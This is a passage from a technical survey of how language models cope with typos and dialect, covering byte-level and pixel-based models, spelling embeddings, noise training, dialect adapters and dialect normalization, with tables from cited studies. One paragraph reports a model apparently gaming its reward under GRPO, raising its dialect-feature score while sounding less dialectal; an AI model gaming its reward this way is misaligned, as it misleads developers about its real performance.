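Zhang and colleagues did test letter manipulation, and the converted model is clearly better at it. On CUTE, an English benchmark of such tasks, conversion raised the model's score without reasoning from 75.2 to 84.0. In one CUTE item, a model has to swap the *h* and the *a* in *that*. Pagnoni and colleagues' byte-level model correctly wrote *taht*, while the token-based model wrote *that*.

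A token-based model can learn to recognise misspelled words, such as *taht* for *that*, from the many typos on the web, without being able to spell out its own tokens. Producing *taht* on request is a different skill, because it requires knowing which letters make up the word.

Pagnoni and colleagues' results suggest that the two skills can develop separately. Llama 3.1 nearly matched their byte-level model on damaged text but scored 20.0 on CUTE, compared with the byte-level model's 54.1. The answer format probably explains some of that gap, since Llama 3.1 scored zero on a task of choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, where guessing would score about half. The byte-level model also scored 99.9% on spelling, compared with 1.1% for the token-based model trained on the same text, but it led that model by only 4.4 points when characters were dropped.

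Letter skills matter when someone asks for a rhyme, a crossword answer or the number of *r*'s in *strawberry*. Even on these tasks, reasoning reduces the advantage of reading bytes. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.4 on CUTE before conversion and 91.2 after.

The same distinction matters for judging whether patches do harm. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) trained small models from scratch with different mixtures of layers that work on bytes and layers that work on patches cut at spaces. The training data included examples of the CUTE tasks. The table shows some of the larger models, which have about 400 million parameters and 24 layers.

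| Model | CUTE score | Output speed |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on bytes | 76.6 | 1.0 |
| 12 layers on patches, late in the model | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| 18 layers on patches, spread through the model | 68.1 | 1.9 |
| 18 layers on patches, early in the model | 54.9 | 1.9 |
| Tokens | 39.7 | 3.6 |

The model with 18 patch layers near the start most resembles Bolmo and the Byte Latent Transformer, and it is the worst of the byte-level models at manipulating letters. Spreading the patch layers through the model gave a much higher score at the same speed. In smaller, 12-layer models, Edman and Fraser found that attention matters most. With ten layers working on patches, the CUTE score was 0.1, and it rose to 44.0 when the attention in those layers could again compare individual bytes.

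Patches are therefore a compromise for speed, and a byte-level model can work without them, as the 27-billion-parameter conversion also shows. Edman and Fraser did not test misspelled input, so their results don't show whether removing patches would help with typos. Other evidence on models without patches is mixed. Tao and colleagues' character-level embedding model tolerated noise better than the token-based ones, but the byte-level model in TokSuite had hardly any advantage.

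### Adding spelling to tokens, and reading pictures of words

Two other designs try to get some of the benefits of bytes without the longer sequences. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, keep the tokenizer but add the spelling of each token to its vector:

e(t) = ½ [e_token(t) + (1/α) Σ_i R_i(b_i)]

Here e_token(t) is the ordinary vector for token t, b_i is the vector for the i-th of its first 16 bytes, R_i rotates that vector to mark its position in the token, and α keeps the two parts about equally large. Without R_i, *on* and *no* would have the same spelling part. The tokens for *heater* and *Heater* share five letter vectors from the start, so the model doesn't have to learn each token's spelling separately. *HEATER* and *heater* share no letter vectors, because capitals have their own byte values.

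This adds almost no computation. In a model with about 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting a letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and most ordinary benchmark scores rose slightly. Rabe and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as 8% more computation in training. These gains are for spelling questions and clean text. The tokenizer would still split a misspelled word into pieces such as *he*, *a*, *y* and *er*, and the model would still have to put them together, though it would have their letters.

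Pixel-based models read text as images. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) draw each word as a 50-by-20-pixel image and convert it into a vector. The model takes these vectors as input but still predicts text tokens. The image of *day* looks almost the same if its *a* is replaced with the Cyrillic *а*, although a tokenizer treats the two letters as different characters.

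Researchers compared a small pixel-based model with a token-based one trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles. With 10% of the characters replaced, the pixel-based model's perplexity rose from 139 to 185, while the token-based model's rose from 269 to 18,581. However, each model trained for only five hours, and their perplexity on clean text was too high for either to serve as an assistant.

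Yang and colleagues designed the method to counter deliberate disguises, in which people substitute look-alike foreign characters to get past a filter. Typos rarely produce look-alikes. In *heayer*, the *y* doesn't look like the *t* in *heater*, so the picture stays similar only because the other five letters match.

### Dialect, unfamiliar words and paraphrases

Byte input can help only where a message's spelling is unusual. The words in "My landlord ain't fixed the heater, and it be freezing in here" are all spelled in the ordinary way, so reading the sentence as bytes gives no extra clue that *be* means "is regularly". A byte-level model has to learn this from text in African American English (AAE), just as a token-based one does.

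Reading bytes is more promising for nonstandard spellings. *Runnin'* shares its first six bytes with *running*, whereas a tokenizer may split the two words into different pieces. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues in which models that read images coped better with varied dialect spellings than text-based models did. But spelling is only part of what makes dialect difficult. AAE also uses common words such as *up* and *in* differently, and reading bytes doesn't help with these because every tokenizer already handles them easily.

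The bytes of an unfamiliar word are easy to read but don't reveal its meaning unless the word resembles one the model has learned. Translation results provide some indirect evidence of how much reading bytes helps with dialect. Pagnoni and colleagues' byte-level model averaged 14.0 when translating from 27 languages into English, and the token-based model trained on the same text averaged 12.1. These scores measure overlap with a human translation. The gain was large for Bengali (4.7 to 12.7), which has its own script, and small for Cape Verdean Creole (20.3 to 20.9), which uses Latin letters and takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese. Creole is the closer parallel to an English dialect, so these results suggest that reading bytes gives a small benefit for dialect at most.

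Byteification may weaken a model's grasp of dialect. The 27-billion-parameter model lost much of its ability in languages that were missing from the conversion text. A model could similarly lose ability in a dialect that rarely appears in that text, especially if the text is mostly encyclopedia articles in the standard variety.

There is no obvious reason to expect byte-level models to handle paraphrases better. "Is it legal to withhold rent?" and "Can I stop paying rent?" both consist of common words. The answer changes when two options are nearly tied and the new wording changes which one the model picks, and reading the words as bytes doesn't make the options less close.

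None of these results comes from testing a byte-level language model on dialect or paraphrases, so these expectations are based on how the models work. Pagnoni and colleagues' pair of models would suit such a test because both were trained on the same text. Researchers could give both models the ReDial problems in standard English, in AAE, and in AAE with only the spelling standardized. If byte input helps only with spelling, the byte-level model's advantage should disappear on the third version.

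## Training models to understand dialect

A model has to learn dialect from its training text, whether it reads tokens or bytes. Developers can train it on real dialect, which contains the right words and grammar but is scarce, or they can use a program to alter standard text and hope that what the model learns transfers to real dialects. The program can produce any amount of altered text, but only with the kinds of variation that someone programmed.

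### Six versions of one training run

Artificial variation needs no text from the dialect itself. To find out which kind works best, Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on German, Italian and Arabic web text. They compared six conditions:

- Base: no further training.
- Clean text: further training on unaltered text.
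- Character noise: random letter changes, as in the noise training for typos.
- Sound-based noise: letters change according to typical sound differences between related varieties, so German *heute* ("today") can become *höuta*.
- Random tokens: about 5% of the tokens give way to others from the tokenizer's list.
- BPE dropout: the spelling stays the same, but the tokenizer randomly skips some of its merges.

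BPE dropout is a form of subword regularization, which trains a model on varied splits of the same text. The toy tokenizer described earlier turns *heater* into one token. If it skips the last merge, it produces *heat*, *er*, and if it skips the merge of *a* and *t*, it produces *he*, *a*, *t*, *er*. The model therefore trains on correctly spelled words in unusual pieces. Srivastava and Chiang set the rates so that BPE dropout and sound-based noise broke words up about as much as character noise did, which helps separate the effect of unusual splits from that of unusual spellings.

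They froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors using only examples in the standard variety, and then tested the classifier on dialect. They did not test the models' replies. The tasks were to identify what a user wants (intent), mark details such as the time of an alarm (slots), find names, and classify topics and sentiment. The table gives average scores on dialect, using accuracy for tasks that label a whole sentence and F1 for slots and names. Apart from the base, each score is an average over three training runs.

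| Task | Base | Clean text | BPE dropout | Random tokens | Sound-based noise | Character noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German intent | 61.1 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| German slots | 14.7 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| German names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Italian intent | 70.4 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| Italian slots | 18.1 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
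| Italian names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.6 |
| Arabic topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| Arabic sentiment | 54.5 | 59.1 | 59.4 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 59.3 |
| Arabic names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 50.1 | 52.7 |
| Average | 48.6 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 52.9 |

### How much of the gain comes from noise

Further training improved on the base model in 43 of 45 comparisons, by 3.0 points on average. Scores on the standard varieties also rose, by 0.79 points on average. The one clear exception was German slots, where the standard score fell from 30.8 to between 28.2 and 28.7 in every condition, including clean text.

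Srivastava and Chiang credit these gains to artificial variation, but nine of the 45 comparisons involve clean text, which has none. Clean text alone raised dialect scores by 2.8 points on average. BPE dropout, random tokens and sound-based noise did no better, with gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points. Only character noise clearly beat clean text, with a gain of 4.3 points. About two thirds of that gain may come from training on more German, Italian and Arabic, which made up little of Llama 2's original training data.

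Noise helped most in German intent detection. Training on clean text raised the dialect score from 61.1 to 65.4, and training with character noise raised it to 71.2. The standard score rose from 94.2 to 95.5 in both cases, so the gap between standard and dialect shrank by 9% with clean text and 27% with character noise. For example, the base model's classifier labeled the South Tyrolean request "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking, while the one trained with character noise labeled it correctly.

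The benefit also varies between dialects of the same language. For Swiss German, clean text lowered the intent score from 53.0 to 51.9, while character noise raised it to 60.0. For Bavarian, clean text raised the score from 62.8 to 71.7, and character noise added another 6 points.

Compared with training on clean text, training on text with character noise raised scores by an average of 3.8 points on the German tasks and 0.7 on the Italian ones, but not at all on the Arabic ones. This may be because the German dialects in these tests differ from the standard largely in spelling, which character noise alters, while the Italian and Arabic varieties also differ more in vocabulary. Another possible reason for the Arabic result is that Llama 2's tokenizer already splits Arabic almost into single letters, so dialect spelling hardly changes the number of tokens per word (5.43 in the standard variety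 and 5.46 in dialect).

Unusual token splits can't be the whole explanation, though. The tokenizer breaks up Italian dialect words more than German ones, yet Italian gained less. BPE dropout, which trains a model on many unusual splits, did worse than training on clean text on seven of the nine tasks. Learning to recognise a word in unfamiliar pieces seems to help less than learning to recognise it when some letters have changed.

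A smaller test with Qwen2-7B, which was trained on far more multilingual text, supports the idea that clean text made up for gaps in Llama 2's training. Clean text lowered Qwen's dialect score on four of six German and Arabic tasks and raised it on the other two, by at most 1.7 points. Character noise still raised the score from 61.9 to 70.3 on German intent and from 62.2 to 67.9 on Arabic sentiment, but changed the other four scores by little more than a point. Each figure comes from a single run.

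To see what the training had changed inside Llama 2, Srivastava and Chiang compared its vectors for the same sentence in the standard variety and in dialect. For German, the cosine similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.85 after training on clean text and to 0.90 after training with character noise. Dialects whose similarity rose more after noise training also tended to gain more accuracy (a correlation of 0.81). They conclude that character noise works by making the model's vectors for the two varieties more similar. However, seven of the eleven dialects in that comparison are Arabic, where similarity started at 0.99 and could hardly rise, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between Arabic and the two European languages.

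It is unclear how much this training would help an assistant's users. A model's vectors may contain the information a classifier needs to recognise a request for an alarm even when the model replies badly, and the reverse can also happen. The tests also leave out African American English (AAE), where practice with changed letters should help less because most words have ordinary spellings.

### Some kinds of variation need far more text

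A model needs different amounts of text to learn a dialect's spelling, grammar and vocabulary. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, tested this by inventing varieties of English that each differ from standard English in one way. For each variety, they applied one rule to Wikipedia text, fine-tuned BERT on varying amounts of the result, and had it fill in a hidden word in 931 test sentences. The table shows the percentage of hidden tokens it got right for six of the nine rules.

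| Rule | Example | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap similar consonants | *boots* → *poodz* | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Split words at random | *boots* → *boot*, *s* | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Split words into letters | *boots* → *b*, *o*, *o*, *t*, *s* | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Drop grammatical endings | *boots* → *boot* | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
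| Use a more specific word | *boot* → *buskin* | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Use the opposite word | *hot* → *cold* | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

The untrained model got 58.8% right on unaltered text. After training on 264 sentences, BERT had learned much of the rule about dropped endings but almost nothing about words with new uses. Of these changes, dropped endings are the closest to a difference in dialect grammar. Increasing the training text from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences added 20 points for more specific words but only 3.5 for swapped consonants. On the new spellings, the model soon stopped improving, with a score well below its score on unaltered text.

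This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of character noise, because the tasks differ. BERT had to produce the altered spelling, whereas models in the later study only had to recognise what a sentence was about. A model can understand *poodz* as *boots* without being able to predict that the writer would spell it that way. The random splits were impossible to predict exactly, which may partly explain why more data didn't help with them. All of these results come from single runs with a small model from 2018.

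In this experiment, altering every training sentence worked better than altering half, by about 4 points on average. That result is a poor guide for training an assistant, because the scores cover only altered text. Leaving half the documents unaltered, as in the 2026 study, should help preserve performance on the standard variety.

The results for new words and meanings are more relevant to dialect vocabulary. In Indian English, *prepone* means to move something to an earlier time. A model can't learn that meaning from random letter changes or from any amount of standard text without the word. The same goes for dialect uses of familiar words, such as *in* and *up* in the AAE version of the ReDial benchmark. A model may need many real examples of these uses before its performance improves.

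### Training on 18 varieties of English

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three models on real speech and writing from the International Corpus of English, which samples regional varieties by the same criteria. They obtained about 20 million tokens of usable text from 18 varieties, including Nigerian, Indian, Jamaican and Scottish English.

They first continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on this text, then fine-tuned them on ordinary requests and replies. Finally, they trained the models to prefer replies with Australian, Indian or Northern British features over standard ones. One method for this, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred reply in a pair relative to the other.

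The table shows scores after each stage. GLUE is a collection of language tasks in standard English. VALUE is a version of GLUE in which a program has inserted AAE grammar. The sarcasm test uses British, Indian and Australian English.

| Model and test | Original | After dialect text | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 74.2 |
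| Qwen, GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen, VALUE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Qwen, sarcasm | 37.5 | 42.8 | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama, GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| Llama, VALUE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama, sarcasm | 38.3 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma, BIG-Bench Hard | 48.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Gemma, GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
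| Gemma, VALUE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Gemma, sarcasm | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

Training on real dialect text alone made all three models worse on both GLUE and VALUE. On the two tests of British, Indian and Australian English, only Qwen clearly improved, gaining 5.3 points on sarcasm and 3.8 on sentiment (from 86.1 to 89.9). Gemma's sarcasm score fell from 34.4 to 12.5. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so the dialect text may have disrupted its ability to follow instructions.

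Instruction tuning then affected the three models very differently. Qwen's VALUE score rose to 65.6, 9.5 points above the original model's, while its GLUE score remained 4.4 points below. Llama's VALUE score ended about where it had started. Gemma scored 12.0 points lower than the original model on GLUE and 9.1 points lower on VALUE.

The gap between GLUE and VALUE scores narrowed for all three models, from 12.3 points to below zero for Qwen, from 9.7 to 5.5 for Llama and from 10.0 to 7.1 for Gemma. But a narrower gap alone does not show that the training worked. Nearly all of Llama's narrowing came from lower scores on standard English, and Gemma's scores fell on both benchmarks.

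Even Qwen's improvement may not come from dialect text. Its VALUE score fell during the dialect stage and rose only with instruction tuning, which used standard English. Painter and colleagues did not instruction-tune the original models without the dialect stage, and they did not continue pretraining on the same amount of standard text. The clean-text control in Srivastava and Chiang's study shows how much such a comparison can matter.

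Qwen's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 70.0 to 55.9 after training on dialect text and to 53.7 after instruction tuning, then rose to 74.2 with DPO. Two other preference methods brought it back to 73.0. Painter and colleagues don't know why the score recovered. Training a model to prefer replies with dialect features is unlikely to teach it to reason, so Qwen had probably kept that ability, and the earlier stages may have disrupted how it gave its answers. Developers can't count on such a recovery, because Gemma regained only part of its loss, and the two other methods lowered Llama's score from 45.6 to 30.7 and 34.1.

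Training on real dialect can do less damage than this. Painter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues in which continued pretraining narrowed the gap for Québec French with little loss on general tests.

### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model that handles dialect better doesn't automatically write in it. Painter and colleagues gave the models 25 casual questions, such as what makes a good breakfast, and searched the replies for dialect features. They found almost none before training, after training on the dialect text, or after ordinary instruction tuning. For Indian English, which they examined most closely, the features appeared only when they instead tuned the models on replies that a program had converted to the dialect.

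Even then, the features were often missing. Among models trained for a single variety, those trained for Indian English used at least one detected feature in 37.7% of replies, compared with 10.0% for Northern British and 3.3% for Australian English. The detector finds only clear cases, so the true shares are probably higher. In blind comparisons with Llama's ordinary instruction-tuned version, annotators judged the dialect-tuned version more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English, 87% for Northern British and 48% for Australian English, excluding ties. Each variety had only two annotators, and they often disagreed.

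Rewarding dialect features directly did not work well. In the two preference methods other than DPO, the model writes four replies to each prompt, and a program scores them by

R = 0.8 × (dialect features) + 0.1 × (meaning, first measure) + 0.1 × (meaning, second measure)

The model then learns to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. One of these methods, GRPO, achieved the highest feature scores in all three model families. But when the researchers counted features with a separate tool, Qwen's replies had 0.87 per 1,000 tokens after GRPO, down from 2.34. The model had apparently learned to raise its score without sounding more like a speaker of the dialect.

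Training a model to write in dialect doesn't reliably improve its understanding of dialect either. Qwen scored 53 to 58 on VALUE after tuning on dialectal replies, compared with 65.6 after tuning on ordinary ones. The other two models did better with dialectal replies: Llama scored 45 to 48, up from 43.8 with ordinary replies, and Gemma scored 49 to 51, up from 43.7. These differences are hard to interpret because the two sets of training data also differed in other ways, and VALUE tests AAE grammar rather than the varieties the models were learning to write. A developer who only wants an assistant to understand dialect can skip training on dialectal replies.

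### Small adapters for each dialect

Developers can train an adapter, a small set of added weights such as LoRA's, for each dialect without changing the rest of the model. They can remove the adapter for users of the standard variety, who then get the original model, so performance on standard text doesn't drop as long as the system identifies the variety correctly.

*TADA* (2023) uses a program to add dialect grammar to standard sentences, then trains an adapter so that the model's internal representation of each altered sentence resembles that of the original. Because this training doesn't depend on a particular task, developers can combine a dialect adapter with existing adapters for tasks such as judging sentiment. The method made models consistently more robust on the GLUE tasks, but every dialect needs its own training data and adapter.

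Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, tried to avoid this with a method called HyperLoRA. It works as follows:

1. Linguists have recorded which grammatical features occur in each variety of English and how common they are. HyperLoRA turns this record into a list of numbers, d, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature.
2. A second network, g, reads d and the position of a layer, and produces the adapter weights for that layer.
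3. A program converts standard sentences into several dialects, and the model reads them with the matching adapters.
4. Training adjusts g, and nothing else, until the model represents the dialect sentences much like the standard ones.

For a new dialect, a developer enters its features and g produces an adapter without any further training.

The fourth step can't simply compare the first word with the first, the second with the second, and so on. An East Anglian speaker may say "the man I met's girlfriend", where the standard version is "the girlfriend of the man I met". The words come in a different order, and their number differs. HyperLoRA therefore uses the earth mover's distance, the lowest total cost of matching one set of vectors to another. If x_i are the vectors for the dialect sentences and y_j those for the standard ones, it is

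W = min over π Σ_i Σ_j π_ij c(x_i, y_j)

where c is the squared difference between two vectors and π_ij is how much of x_i the method matches to y_j. *Girlfriend* can match *girlfriend* wherever it stands. In practice, HyperLoRA uses a faster approximation of this distance.

Xiao and colleagues trained g on four dialects at a time and tested it on a fifth, using RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, HyperLoRA did about as well as TADA trained on roughly 250 examples of the new dialect. That number fell to about 50 for AAE and about 25 for colloquial Singaporean English, which shares few features with the other four dialects. HyperLoRA beat a model without dialect adapters on most GLUE tasks, but Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not close the gap completely.

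HyperLoRA used the same program to make the dialect sentences for training and testing, so these results show that a model can learn the program's rules. Real speakers also use words and phrases that the rules leave out, as the ReDial prompts show, and an adapter can't learn these from the program's sentences.

Newer work applies adapters to larger models. Painter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Maheshwari and colleagues that combines LoRA adapters with a mixture of experts, in which a small network routes each input to specialised parts of the model. The method is meant to make models more robust to dialect in classification tasks, not to make them write dialect.

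*Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) trains separate LoRA adapters for Arabic dialects, some on dialect text to improve fluency and others on translations to keep the meaning accurate, then merges them. To make its replies more dialectal, the system generates 20 candidates and keeps the one with the highest dialect score. Doing this for every message would make an assistant's replies far more expensive.

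### Data for every dialect

Developers can create training data with character noise from standard text alone, and one of Srivastava and Chiang's training runs took about 30 hours on a single graphics card. Real dialect data is much harder to obtain. Xiao and colleagues count more than 70 dialects of English, so even 250 labelled examples for each would total at least 17,500, and developers would have to find annotators who speak each dialect.

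Raw dialect text needs no labels, but it is also scarce. Some of the teams behind the International Corpus of English didn't reply to Painter and colleagues, and some of the material was unusable. Cleaning left the researchers with 52% of the text they had. The 18 varieties together came to less than a third of the 64 million tokens that Kojima and colleagues used to train a model to cope with typos. Much of the corpus comes from court proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts, so it contains little of the casual language people use with an assistant.

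One dialect may need more than one set of training data. Egyptians write their dialect, which has over 100 million native speakers, in both Arabic and Latin letters. *MixtureKit* (2025) trained a separate expert model on each script and combined the two with the original model, sending each piece of text to suitable experts. The combined model is larger than any of its parts, but it uses only two of its three experts on a given input.

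More data doesn't guarantee equal performance on standard and dialect text. Srivastava and Chiang cite a 2024 study by Faisal and colleagues that still found a gap between the two after fine-tuning on the dialect. Speakers also vary in how much they use their dialect's features, so an adapter trained on an average speaker may not suit someone who uses only a few of them.

An assistant with separate models or adapters for different dialects also has to choose one before it reads the message properly. A short request may contain no sign of the user's dialect, and even Claude Opus 4.1 had trouble telling varieties of English apart in *DialectLLM*. A wrong choice could make the answer worse than the original model's. A single model trained on many varieties avoids this choice, but any damage from the training affects every user, including those who write in the standard variety.

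## Converting dialect to the standard language

Instead of training a model on dialect, a developer can use a program to rewrite the user's message in the standard variety and have the model answer the rewritten version. Researchers call this step dialect normalization. An assistant can also reply in the standard variety whatever the user writes. Standardization of dialect covers both methods, and neither teaches the model to understand dialect.

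Unlike spelling correction, conversion changes text that the writer typed exactly as intended. It is closer to translation, and three tests help to judge it:

1. Does the meaning survive? The converted message should call for the same answer as the original.
2. Does the model do any better on the unconverted text? If its score falls back as soon as someone switches the converter off, the model has learned nothing about the dialect.
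3. Does the reply still suit the writer? Its tone and variety should be ones that this person would accept.

A converter in front of an unchanged model always fails the second test. It may still be worth having, because when the converter works the user gets a better answer, but the developer has to keep it running for as long as the model has trouble with the dialect.

### "She be working" and "she is working"

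In "she be working", *be* means that she works regularly, but not necessarily now. Linguists call this habitual *be*, and the tenant's "it be freezing" uses it too. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) discuss the sentence "He be working" and, citing Stewart (2014), treat it as part of AAE's own system for marking aspect, which is how an action is spread over time. They also cite Lisa Green's *African American English: A Linguistic Introduction* (2002) for the wider point that AAE has its own grammatical rules. They warn that a model may accept the sentence as valid but explain it as a "relaxed" form of standard English. A converter built on such a model would probably write "he is working".

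| AAE sentence | Meaning | Can it be true while she is asleep? | Word-for-word conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| She be working | She works regularly | Yes | She is working |
| She working | She is working now | No | She is working |

The conversion turns two different statements into one, so a model that reads only the result can't recover which one the writer made. The two can call for different advice. "The heater be banging" means the noise keeps coming back, so the tenant should note when it happens and ask for a repair. If the assistant reads "the heater is banging" instead, it may advise them to switch the heater off at once.

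Conversion can preserve this information. For example, "She usually works" keeps the habitual meaning, but a converter can produce it only if it handles habitual *be* correctly. The converter therefore needs the knowledge of dialect that the answering model lacks.

### What a converter removed from Greek proverbs

Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules*, built a converter for Greek dialects that doesn't need a large collection of matched dialect and standard sentences. It works in two steps:

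1. A program replaces certain sequences of letters according to known differences between the dialect and standard Greek. It has 14 such rules and applies different ones to Northern, Southern and Pontic dialects.
2. A language model receives the result, the name of the region and three examples of good conversions. The prompt tells it to keep the style and to replace only words that standard Greek lacks.

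Without these instructions, the models tended to treat dialect as a sign of informality and wrote overly formal text. They also replaced words that the dialect and the standard language share.

The rules prevent some serious mistakes. Northern speakers pronounce the article *o* ("the") as *u*, and the resulting spelling looks like the start of the standard word for "neither". Without the rules, a language model changed "God and the neighbour" in one Northern proverb to "Neither God nor the neighbour", while the full method converted it correctly.

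Three native Greek speakers rated a sample of the conversions from 1 to 5 on "form" (how fluent and free of dialect the result was) and "meaning" (how well it preserved the original meaning and style).

| Converter | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rules and examples | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| GPT-4o, examples only | 4.46 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, rules and examples | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, examples only | 2.52 | 2.34 |

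The choice of language model matters more than the rules. With GPT-4o, the best version scores close to the maximum, but Dimakis and colleagues acknowledge that the raters didn't have native knowledge of every dialect and may not have noticed every loss of meaning. Most failures involved dialect words with no related word in standard Greek. Spelling rules don't help with these, so the model had to guess from the context.

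To check what the conversion had removed, the researchers then trained classifiers to predict which region a proverb came from. On the original text, the best classifier had an average F1 score of 0.33 and reached 0.81 for some regions. On the converted text, the best average was 0.13, and no region exceeded 0.35. The conversion had removed most of the clues to a speaker's origin, though some of these clues were probably the spelling conventions of whoever wrote the proverbs down rather than dialect.

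Conversion also made the content easier to compare. The researchers used a model trained on standard Greek to group regions by the similarity of their proverbs. With the original text, it put Pontus and Cyprus, which are far apart and unrelated, in one group and all other regions in the other. With the converted text, it roughly separated islands and coasts from the mainland. An assistant can often discard dialect in this way, because a question about fractions has the same answer everywhere. But conversion removes information the assistant needs if the user asks about a local custom and their dialect is the only clue to where they live.

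### Whether conversion raises scores

Some of the strongest evidence for conversion comes from Vietnamese, whose standard variety follows the Northern dialect. In *ViDia2Std*, Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026) had native speakers rewrite 13,657 Facebook comments from all 63 provinces into standard Vietnamese, then trained small models on these pairs to do the conversion automatically.

One of their examples is a dialect sentence that means "My wife doesn't know you". Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it as "I don't know where you are", and Claude Sonnet 4 as "I don't know what you're saying". Both models translated the standard version correctly. This is the reverse of the problem with habitual *be*, because here conversion preserved the meaning that the models lost when they translated the dialect directly.

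The researchers then had six systems translate 600 dialect sentences into English, with and without conversion, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each translation was acceptable. The table shows the percentage of acceptable translations and the number of sentences whose verdict changed.

| System | Unconverted | Converted | Became acceptable | Became unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 11.3 | 22.3 | 88 | 22 |
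| Google Cloud | 38.3 | 45.8 | 88 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.0 | 57.0 | 102 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 51.3 | 64.2 | 125 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.5 | 63.2 | 102 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.8 | 67.0 | 78 | 47 |

All six systems improved, by 9 points on average, but 252 translations got worse while 583 got better. Ta and colleagues examined the 252 and attributed 44 to errors by the converter, 90 to inconsistent judging and 118 to translation systems that mishandled a correct conversion. They take this as evidence that the converter is reliable, but in those 118 cases the user would still have received a better translation without it. The researchers didn't examine the 583 improvements, some of which must also come from inconsistent judging.

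Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest without conversion, gained the least from it, and had the most harm relative to benefit. Stronger models may therefore gain less from a converter while its mistakes still harm their performance, though six systems are too few to establish a trend.

Conversion also helped a small sentiment classifier, raising its accuracy on 1,603 comments from 50.6% to 62.1%. It corrected 265 wrong answers but made 80 correct ones wrong. On positive comments it lowered accuracy, correcting 12 answers and making 28 wrong. Language models labeled the comments for this test, so some labels may be wrong.

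We can't tell from these results how much of the gap the conversion closed, because Ta and colleagues don't report scores on the standard version that a person wrote for each comment. Those scores would supply the missing C in the closure formula. The annotators also cleaned up typos and abbreviations in the dialect text first, so the converter would probably do worse on comments as people post them.

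In a test more relevant to English assistants, Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each ReDial problem in standard English before answering it. Scores on the AAE problems generally rose, but they stayed below the models' scores on the standard English problems without the instruction. The instruction also tended to raise scores on the standard English problems, which contain no dialect to convert, so some of the benefit probably comes from restating the problem or from writing more before answering.

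The results were published as a chart without exact figures, so the share of the gap between AAE and standard English scores that closed can't be calculated. It must be below 100%, because the AAE scores ended below the old standard scores, and the standard scores had mostly gone up. The models also tended to produce more tokens, so an AAE speaker who pays by the token would pay more and still get worse answers.

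The converter's mistakes limit how well this approach can work. Zhou and colleagues had a language model convert standard questions into AAE and back, and they report 93.7% semantic equivalence with the originals. If that is the share of questions that kept their meaning, about one in sixteen changed meaning during the two conversions. AAE from real speakers, with phrases such as "wrap it up", should be harder to convert.

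Separate conversion rules for each dialect, like separate adapters, help only if the system identifies the dialect correctly. *DialectLLM* tested whether models could identify nine varieties of English, and for one variety no model reached an average accuracy of 40%.

### Prompts that leave the dialect in place

A developer can also keep the dialect and change the instructions around it. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU exam questions. A language model had converted the questions into AAE using 11 grammatical features, and AAE speakers gave a sample of its conversions about 8 out of 10 for realism. The researchers compared five kinds of prompt:

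- Expert teacher: the model answers as a professor of the subject.
- Cultural context: the prompt adds cultural and historical background, such as information about race.
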